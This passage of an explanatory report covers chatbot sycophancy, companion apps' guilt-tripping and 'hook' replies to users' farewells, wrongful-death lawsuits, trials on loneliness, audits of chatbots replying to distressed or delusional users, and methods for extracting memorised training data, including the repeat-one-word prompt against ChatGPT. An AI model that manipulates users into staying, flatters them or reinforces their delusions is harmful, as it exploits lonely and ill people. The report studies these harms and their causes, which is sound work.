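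OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told reporters that the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable for most users, but a return rate can't distinguish a satisfied student from someone who has come to depend on the chatbot.

The reporting shows that OpenAI used return rates when it chose between finished versions of the model, but not that it trained the model to bring people back. Choosing this way influences a model less than reinforcement learning does, though it can still favour the most flattering version.

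After withdrawing the HH update, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted at the time that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y". Company leaders had already received emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The extra reward in HH can't have caused what people saw in March. OpenAI said in its first explanation that it normally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, so ratings may have shaped GG in some other way, but nothing public shows how much they counted. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

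GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told OpenAI staff that the safer version was not connecting with people. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Companion apps that answer a goodbye with guilt

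People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old chatbot for casual talk, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. In the longest conversations, the share was over half. Software can use a farewell to detect when someone is about to leave, so the researchers studied how companion apps respond to it.

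The researchers had GPT-4o play a user in six popular apps. In each app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the chatbot, said something like "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the answer. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and sorted the answers by hand. They counted an answer as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving early, claimed that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss out on, or described physically holding the user back.

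PolyBuzz gave such answers to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. The abstract also refers to "1,200 real farewells", although a model wrote the user's side of every conversation.

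The largest category, about a third of the manipulative answers, appealed to guilt about leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Friends say this to each other without manipulating anyone, so a stricter reader might count fewer answers as manipulative. An answer in which the character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" is harder to excuse.

To test whether these answers work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye, received one of six answers, five of them manipulative, and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the same five manipulative answers or a neutral one, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

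| Chatbot's answer to the farewell | Average number of messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| A hook: it wants "to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint: it grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure: it complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Guilt: the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 47.9 |
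| Neediness: it exists "solely" for the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The hook produced nearly 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye, an increase of more than 14-fold, hence the paper's headline figure of "14x". Participants sent three or four messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Participants kept writing after the hook because they were curious, and often after other replies because they were angry. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect.

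The results in the last column are worrying because they suggest that customers won't always leave when a chatbot manipulates them. They do seem to resent neediness and force. But the hook, by far the most effective tactic, made people no more likely to say they would quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral answer.

The experiment probably overstates how well a hook would keep someone chatting who had a reason to leave, because participants said goodbye only on the researchers' instructions. The hook was also an unfinished thought that invited a reply, which the neutral answer did not. A harmless question, such as whether to save a recipe before closing, might have drawn many replies too, but the study did not test one. The researchers did not measure loneliness or follow participants afterwards, so the results cover extra messages but not harm.

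The messages people sent after saying goodbye matter most for training. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. Some were apologetic and offered to come back later, and others wrote things like "weirdo...". Under the labels Chai Research used in 2023, all of these messages would count as successes for the chatbot, including the annoyed ones.

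That makes training on users' behaviour a plausible cause, but the differences between the apps don't fully fit that explanation. Among the five apps that clung at all, Chai had the lowest share of clinging replies, although its maker published the clearest account of rewarding continued conversation. Talkie, whose maker MiniMax penalises replies without a "hook", had one of the highest. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023. Rewards can also discourage clinging, since Meta found that people often give a thumbs up as they say good night. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning.

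### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

The plaintiffs in a series of American lawsuits claim that companies designed chatbots to create dependence and that people died as a result. The first such wrongful-death suit was filed in October 2024 against Character.AI, its founders and Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege in their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, that the chatbot had become his "confidant and therapist". They claim negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. They also say OpenAI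 could have detected and stopped the conversations, as it did with requests for copyrighted material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged Raine from telling his family, and that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm.

After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. In court it denied that ChatGPT caused the death and argued that the teenager had misused it. Acknowledging that safeguards can weaken is not an admission that ChatGPT was designed to hold users, and the parents do not need to prove such a design to win on negligence.

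Other suits concern delusions. Fortune (2025) reported on one by the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. The estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid beliefs and helped direct them at her. The son's own estate brought a separate case in federal court. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause that case, without deciding whether its claims were true. The judge's reason was that the state proceedings would not resolve all of the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

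California's courts have grouped many of the cases together. In November 2025, lawyers asked for joint handling of eight suits, arguing that OpenAI had fostered dependence through five features: a memory full of intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, insistence on long exchanges, and constant availability. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam Raine's father opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted it in February 2026 and included four more suits. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

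State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as signs that it manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependence. The states could prove the main charge without showing how ChatGPT came to flatter people.

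Private plaintiffs filed four more suits on the same day. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father believes ChatGPT persuaded the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* covered the San Francisco cases on 1 December 2026, it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The rulings so far concern where and how the cases proceed.

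The lawsuits are poor evidence of how often chatbots harm people, or why. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that such crises happen, but not how often, because reporters and lawyers went looking for them. Some of these people might also have fallen ill anyway.

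### What would show the cause

The wording of a reply such as "please don't leave, I need you" doesn't show what caused it. Users may have rewarded similar replies, or paid raters may have preferred them. A developer may have instructed the chatbot to keep people talking, or someone may have designed a jealous character, which is common on apps where users create the characters. A ban on training with users' chats would not prevent replies that come from an instruction or a character's design.

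Companies could tell these causes apart fairly cheaply, at least for models they have kept:

| Possible cause | What the company could do | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings or behaviour | Repeat the training without that reward and change nothing else | The behaviour becomes much rarer |
| Paid raters' preferences | Score clingy and neutral replies with a reward model trained only on raters' choices | The clingy replies score higher |
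| Written instructions | Run the same model with and without them | The behaviour appears mainly with the instructions |
| A character's design | Give the same character to another model, and a plain character to this one | The behaviour follows the character |

These causes can combine, so one comparison is rarely enough. The new instructions OpenAI issued as an emergency change on that Sunday night in April made the model less sycophantic within hours. This doesn't show that the old instructions caused the problem, because an instruction can suppress a habit that came from training. To separate the causes, a company would have to test each version of the model with each set of instructions.

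The evidence that users' ratings contributed to sycophancy is better for GPT-4o than for any other case. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's published account supports this as one factor among several. The company usually tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it may still have a version in which the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was the only change. Running its new sycophancy tests on that version, on GG and on HH would show how much the reward added to the sycophancy. It would also help to know what share of the total reward came from these ratings, which OpenAI has not published.

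The companion apps are much harder to judge. The contrast with Flourish suggests that clinging is avoidable, but a wellness app probably differs from the others in its model, instructions, characters and training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so the results may partly reflect the tastes of the people who wrote those characters. Outsiders could test this by creating the same plain character on each app and saying goodbye to it. To go further, they would need the hidden instructions, the guidelines for paid raters, and versions of the model from before and after training on users' chats.

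Adam Raine, whose case is among the lawsuits, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, so the reward that OpenAI added in its 25 April update can't explain how those conversations started. An earlier use of ratings, the use of paid raters, or the weakening of safeguards that OpenAI described in long conversations might explain it.

Lawyers can demand internal records that researchers never see. The most useful would show the full conversation, which version of the model wrote each reply, the instructions and stored memories it received, and whether the company had placed the user in a test group. Experts could then give several versions the conversation up to a critical message, a hundred times each. If one version gave the harmful reply 40 times and its predecessor 5 times, the update made that reply more likely. This test would still understate or overstate the difference,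 because the person would have written different messages if they had used another version from the first day. A jury also could not determine from it whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently.

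## How lonely and distressed users fare with current chatbots

Lawyers and reporters start with people who have already come to harm and trace what led to it. To find out whether chatbots help or harm people in general, researchers have to recruit participants before anyone knows how they will fare and compare different ways of using a chatbot. Several teams have run such studies, lasting one to four weeks. Others have used donated conversations or simulated patients to study how chatbots reply to people in distress.

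### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the best-known trial. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly gave each participant a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice or one with a more engaging voice, and asked them to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

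Neither the voice nor the topic had a statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes, according to the paper's revised abstract. The first version, from March 2025, drew conclusions about both, such as better results with the engaging voice. Participants were less lonely on average at the end, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the chatbot. People who are unusually lonely when they join a study often feel better a month later anyway.

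The chatbot in the trial behaved quite differently from companion apps that try to keep users talking when they say goodbye. According to an AI classifier, 23% of the text version's messages to the average participant mentioned the value of human relationships, and 15% suggested a social activity.

News coverage focused on the finding that participants who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month with worse scores, whichever version they had. Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

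Her warning is right because participants chose how long to chat, whereas the researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random. Loneliness can lead to heavy use as easily as the reverse. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start but couldn't adjust for what happened to them during the month.

Suppose 1,000 equally lonely people join a trial, and 100 of them go through a bereavement or a separation in the second week. Of those 100, 60 become heavy users, compared with 90 of the other 900. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect at all, and that loneliness ends at 3 for people who suffered a loss and at 2 for everyone else. The average is then:

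heavy users: (60 × 3 + 90 × 2) / 150 = 2.40

light users: (40 × 3 + 810 × 2) / 850 = 2.05

Heavy users look lonelier although the chatbot did nothing to them, and adjusting for loneliness at the start changes nothing, because everyone started equal.

Participants in the trial also used the chatbot lightly, averaging about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. That makes a large harmful effect less plausible for these participants, but the trial can't rule one out for people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night. Researchers could learn more by randomly limiting how long some people chat.

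The team also found that people who had used companion apps before were more dependent at the end of the study, as were people who trusted the chatbot more. But the researchers measured trust only then, so dependence may have produced the trust. They present these findings as ideas for future trials to test.

### Relief today and loneliness next month

Companion apps seem to make people feel less lonely on the day they use them. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas and three co-authors, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In another, which the researchers describe in To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 every day for a week. Those who chatted with a companion each day reported a 16-point drop over the week and were on average 14 points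 less lonely than people who had no companion.

Trials that lasted longer and gave the comparison group something to do have found much less benefit. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Every day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Sam was no better than the journal, and only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

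In a 21-day trial, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which weighs against the view that companions are inherently addictive.

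Differences in what the trials measured and what they compared companions with could explain these results. A daily rating reflects a lift in mood that may be gone by the following week, whereas the Canadian students answered a standard questionnaire about lacking companionship before the trial and again on day 15. Sam did improve the students' mood compared with journaling. When a companion is compared with doing nothing, its measured effect also includes any benefit of having a pleasant daily task. Hermann, a marketing professor whom Schoenberger quotes in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, describes the effect as "momentary relief from loneliness", which fits all of these trials.

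The Canadian team suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can look after someone else. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return the kindness when their partner was a person. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, adds that students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion chatbot might do more for isolated older adults. The widow could be one of them, but none of these trials was about people like her.

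The long-term worry is that chatbots will replace time with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This could happen if, for example, a widow spent her evenings with a chatbot instead of her sister. But people who are already losing touch with friends may also turn to chatbots, so this finding doesn't show which came first.

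### Four weeks with a warmer or a colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial so far, which randomly varied how warm the chatbot was. A sample of 2,028 British adults, matched to the census, talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had found a direction in the internal numbers of Meta's Llama 3.1 that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing an interest in the user's life. Adding this direction made the chatbot warmer, and subtracting it made the chatbot more formal. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). They also randomly assigned emotional or political topics, and whether the chatbot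 remembered earlier chats.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the warm chatbots and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

Warm chatbots, however, increased attachment. People who used them felt sadder when conversations ended than people with cold chatbots did, by 6 points on average, and the difference grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues call this a split between "liking" and "wanting", which psychologists also see in addiction. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. There was about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one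 for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters.

The warm chatbots had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed emotional matters for a month had very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the difference probably reflects a lack of benefit from the emotional conversations more than harm. Memory made almost no difference to any outcome, perhaps because people felt remembered by warm chatbots even when the chatbots had no memory.

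A company that picks the version people rate highest in a first conversation will pick a warm one, and the ratings will overstate how much people like it a month later. The moderately warm version, at +0.5, got the best ratings and produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues place the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.28, and warmth had been rising since 2023. The warmest version put people off, so training on approval may limit open neediness while still favouring the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

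The researchers set the chatbot's warmth themselves, so their trial shows how a warm chatbot affects people, but not how commercial chatbots became warm. Their participants were also ordinary adults, so average effects near zero could hide a small group who did badly.

### What three chatbots do when a user is distressed

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how chatbots replied in about 47,000 turns of conversation. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated some of the transcripts. The rest came from 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that was built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and retained its memory between sessions. An AI model sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress with an outside cause, inner distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, reassurance or a follow-up question.

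The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour, while the inverse method starts with behaviour and works out a reward that would explain it. The estimated probability of reply type a after user message type s is:

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(Q(s, b))

Q is the estimated long-run value of a reply type, and the sum covers all seven types b. If asking a question has a Q one unit higher than giving advice, the chatbot is about 2.7 times as likely to ask as to advise. The results were close to simple counts of how often each reply type followed each kind of message. The estimated reward summarizes what a chatbot does. As Chu and colleagues stress, it doesn't reveal the reward its maker used in training.

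| Chatbot | Conversations | Usual response to distress | Difference for users with more depression, anxiety and loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 386 | Advice, then questions | 27 points fewer follow-up questions after distress with an outside cause |
| Replika | 47 | Follow-up questions | 26 points more follow-up questions after inner distress, and 13 points less agreement with the user's beliefs |
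| Character.AI | 98 | No dominant response | No clear difference |

Only the GPT-4.1 data covered several weeks. The chance that the chatbot asked a follow-up question after a user expressed inner distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth. After distress with an outside cause, it fell by about 20 points. Replies that set a boundary, referred the user elsewhere or disagreed became more common after inner distress. Most of that increase came from boundaries and referrals, with only 8% from disagreement.

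These findings don't easily fit a simple explanation in which chatbots learn to hold vulnerable people's attention. Questions invite replies, so a chatbot that had learned to keep lonely people talking should have asked them more questions over the weeks, but GPT-4.1 asked fewer. Referrals also encourage users to leave the conversation. Replika's habit of asking questions fits the explanation better, but good listeners also ask questions, and Replika agreed less with its most troubled users.

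The result fits better with training on approval. Meta's assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions after training on heart reactions, and Meta's engineers found that people rarely give a thumbs up to a question. Safety training that teaches a model to refer distressed people elsewhere could also reduce the number of questions. The fall over four weeks has a possible harmless explanation too, since a chatbot that remembers the widow's husband has died doesn't need to ask again why the house is quiet. The participants used GPT-4.1 throughout, so the change presumably came from the growing record of earlier chats rather than from retraining.

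The differences between groups of users are much less certain than the change over time. Chu and colleagues call them exploratory, and only five passed the strictest statistical test. All five concerned the topic of conversation rather than the user's mental health. Attachment to the chatbot also had no consistent effect. GPT-4.1 gave strongly attached users more warmth and less advice when they asked for help, while Replika gave its attached users more advice when something had upset them. The Character.AI figures also mix 112 characters, so they are weak evidence about any one character.

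### Simulated patients and healthy controls

Donated conversations differ in too many ways for a fair comparison between chatbots. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play the user instead. Psychiatrists wrote 30 profiles, each combining one of five vulnerabilities with one of six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. The aims included getting a belief confirmed, becoming close to the chatbot and getting permission for something risky. The model played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A second AI model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

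Concern was highest with simulated psychosis and mania and lowest with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It rose as conversations went on, and rose faster when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or to glorify an extreme state of mind. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with a score of 1.02, almost the minimum, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions did better than older ones from every company except xAI. Companies have released more models since, so the ranking is dated, but the spread of scores shows that a chatbot can talk to people in these states without doing much that a judge would rate as concerning.

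Claude models had played the users and judged the replies, which might have favoured Claude. When the researchers used GPT-5 for both roles, Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9, still below the others' scores in the original test. They also asked 27 clinicians to rate some of the exchanges. The correlation between a clinician's ratings and the AI judge's was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings. The judge was therefore about as good as another clinician, though clinicians don't agree much about which replies are concerning.

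The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims, and the chatbots scored significantly better with them. The chatbots could score worse with ill users even if they gave both groups the same replies, so the difference doesn't prove that they treat ill people worse. "Trust your instincts and go for it" is harmless encouragement for a healthy person with a business idea, but dangerous for someone in a manic episode who hasn't slept for three days. Chatbots can therefore harm ill users without targeting them, whereas in the experiments with simulated gameable users, the model had learned to treat those users differently.

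The audit can't measure how often real patients get such replies. The simulated users were told to steer conversations towards a safety failure, and they talked to the models without the consumer apps' filters, instructions and memories. As a stress test, the audit is useful for comparing models and finding the situations in which they fail.

### Chat logs from people in delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One participant had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific discoveries such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was conscious. Most conversations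 were with GPT-4o and some were with GPT-5, but the researchers couldn't establish which model nine of the participants had used.

The researchers defined 28 features of messages and had an AI model search for them. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of their messages, and gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5%. More than 70% of chatbot messages counted as sycophantic, but that figure includes summaries of what the user had just said, which counsellors also use to show they are listening. The AI model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of the messages they checked, but did far worse on some features, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

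The researchers checked the most serious messages by hand and found 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of those cases. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence.

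Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. They lasted over 50% longer after the chatbot implied it was conscious. A company that rewarded continued conversation would therefore have rewarded these replies. But a user already absorbed in a romance with a chatbot will both prompt such replies and keep writing, so the replies may not have made the conversations longer.

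Moore and colleagues chose people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion, so their study can describe what happens in delusional spirals but not how many users enter one. It also has no comparison group. If the chatbot flattered thousands of contented users just as much, flattery alone wouldn't explain why these 19 came to harm. Accounts of milder problems also come from selected groups. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) classified 176 posts from two Reddit forums as mainly about addiction, dependence or chatbots displacing relationships, but one of the forums, ChatbotAddiction, probably attracts people who already see their use as a problem.

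### A shared delusion, and two ways to feed it

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him. He tells the chatbot, which supports his suspicion because it tends to agree with users and adapts to what they have written. Its reply sounds like the view of a knowledgeable outsider, so he becomes more certain and writes his next message with more conviction. The chatbot adapts to that message too, and its next reply supports his suspicion more strongly.

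How far his suspicion grows depends on how strongly he and the chatbot respond to each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of suspicion in his message adds 0.8 points to the chatbot's reply, and each point in the reply adds 0.9 to his own suspicion. An initial rise of 1 point then adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 points after one round, 0.52 after the next, and so on, for a total rise, including the first point, of 1 / (1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 points. If the chatbot is less suggestible and adds only 0.3, the total is about 1.4. If the product of the two numbers reaches 1, his suspicion grows without limit.

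Dohnány and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in people with certain conditions. People with psychosis tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them. Isolated people have fewer friends to suggest innocent explanations, such as that their colleagues are probably just busy. Two of the researchers report similar cases from their own clinics.

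The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both sides, and paranoia on either side increased it on the other. But they had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and no real person's beliefs were involved. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the steps more directly by going back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and changing one message. Making the simulated user's preceding message calmer made the reply much less concerning. Replacing the reply itself with a safer one made the chatbot's later replies slightly safer, by about 0.4 points out of 10, for at least five exchanges. In the real chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots were 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of a user doing so. The step from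 the chatbot's reply to a real person's belief has the least evidence and is the hardest to test ethically.

This loop can occur without training on anyone's chats. Dohnány and colleagues describe a separate process in which training on people's ratings can make chatbots more agreeable.

| | Loop within a conversation | Loop through retraining |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the influence | Earlier messages and stored memories | Ratings or behaviour, which change the model's weights |
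| Who gets the changed replies | The same user | Everyone who uses the new version |
| How fast it works | From one message to the next | From one version to the next |
| What would interrupt it | A chatbot that disagrees, or a fresh chat without memory | Leaving those ratings and signals out of the training |

The loops can strengthen each other. Retraining on approval could raise the 0.8 in the example, and people caught in a spiral would then supply more enthusiastic messages for the next round of training. But none of these studies compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether the company had trained it on users' chats. The trials can show that a chatbot changed how people felt, and the audits and logs can show what it wrote, but none can show what in its training led to a reply.

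A company could test the retraining loop by repeating Kirk and colleagues' trial for longer than a month, with two such versions in place of the warm and cold ones. The trial would need to include people who are already lonely or unwell, with clinicians watching closely, because an average over healthy adults could miss the effects on them.

The widow could not stop a loop that has begun in her own conversations by switching off training, because the chatbot would still read what she has written there.

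## What happens to private chats after training: retention, deletion and sale

The widow could also delete her conversations, which removes them from her chat history and, after a delay, usually from the company's servers. If the company has already trained on them, their effect on the model's weights remains, and the model may be able to reproduce some of her words. A company can also sell stored chats together with the models it trained on them, as Character.AI is now trying to do.

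### Deleting a chat and removing its influence

A conversation used for training leaves traces in several places. The log is stored with the user's account. A filtered copy may be in a training set, along with the replies that models wrote to it and annotators' choices between those replies. The chat has also changed the chatbot's weights, but nobody can find the user's sentences there and delete them, because each training example slightly changes a huge number of weights and later examples change them again.

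| Step | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The user deletes the chat | The log, usually within weeks | Stored memories, training copies no longer linked to the account, the trained model |
| The user opts out of training | Future chats from the training data | Everything the company has already used |
| The company deletes its training copy | The chat's influence on models trained from scratch later | Existing models, and replies they wrote to the chat |
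| The company retrains without the chat | The chat's direct influence | Traces passed on through replies that older models wrote |
| The company destroys the model | That model | Copies held by others, and models trained on its output |

A chat log can remain stored after the user chooses to delete it. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company over copyright wanted them as evidence. The order applied to most consumer chats, and OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted ones ended in September.

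### Why models retain rare and repeated text

Training a language model means lowering its loss, which for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model can predict the end of "I'm so sorry for your ..." from a general knowledge of English. But if the widow tells the chatbot that the code for her key safe is 4817, no general pattern predicts those digits. A model that guesses gives them a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a loss of 9.2, while one that has stored them might give a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. Training therefore favours memorisation, which means storing specific text in a form that someone can recover, when a detail is too unusual to predict any other way.

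Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that a model sometimes has to memorise training data to be as accurate as possible. If the data contain many kinds of case that occur only once or twice, the model has to memorise some of them, because there is no way to tell in advance which will be useful. Many such cases come from people with unusual lives.

Repetition has an even stronger effect. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. The widow never writes exactly the same message twice, but night after night she mentions her husband's name, his illness and the hospital in different words. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024)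 showed that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. A filter that looks only for exact duplicates would therefore leave in much of the repetition that makes a heavy user's story easy to memorise.

### Tests for what a model has kept

The simplest extraction test is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it continues word for word. An attacker who doesn't have the training data can instead generate a large amount of text and look for passages to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They picked 1,800 promising outputs and confirmed that 604 were memorised. Dozens contained people's names or contact details, and some appeared in only one training document.

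Later training can hide memorised text without removing it. ChatGPT seemed to reveal very little until Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked it to repeat one word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, including passages from its training data. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages. These came from the public internet, so the experiment didn't measure how often a chatbot reveals private chats. But it shows that if a model reveals no memorised text when asked ordinary questions, that is only weak evidence that it has memorised none.

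A company can run a more precise test before releasing a model. *The Secret Sharer* (2019), by Carlini and four co-authors, describes how to plant invented secrets in the training data and measure how far each one has risen among all the possibilities:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities. If the model assigns the planted code a higher probability than any other, the code's rank is 1 and its exposure is 13.3. At rank 5,000, the exposure is 1, about what chance would give. By planting some codes once and others 20 times, a company can find out how often a code can appear in the training data before the model memorizes it.

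Membership tests ask whether a given text was in the training data at all. They typically compare the model with a reference model that never saw the text:

score = log P(text, model) − log P(text, reference)

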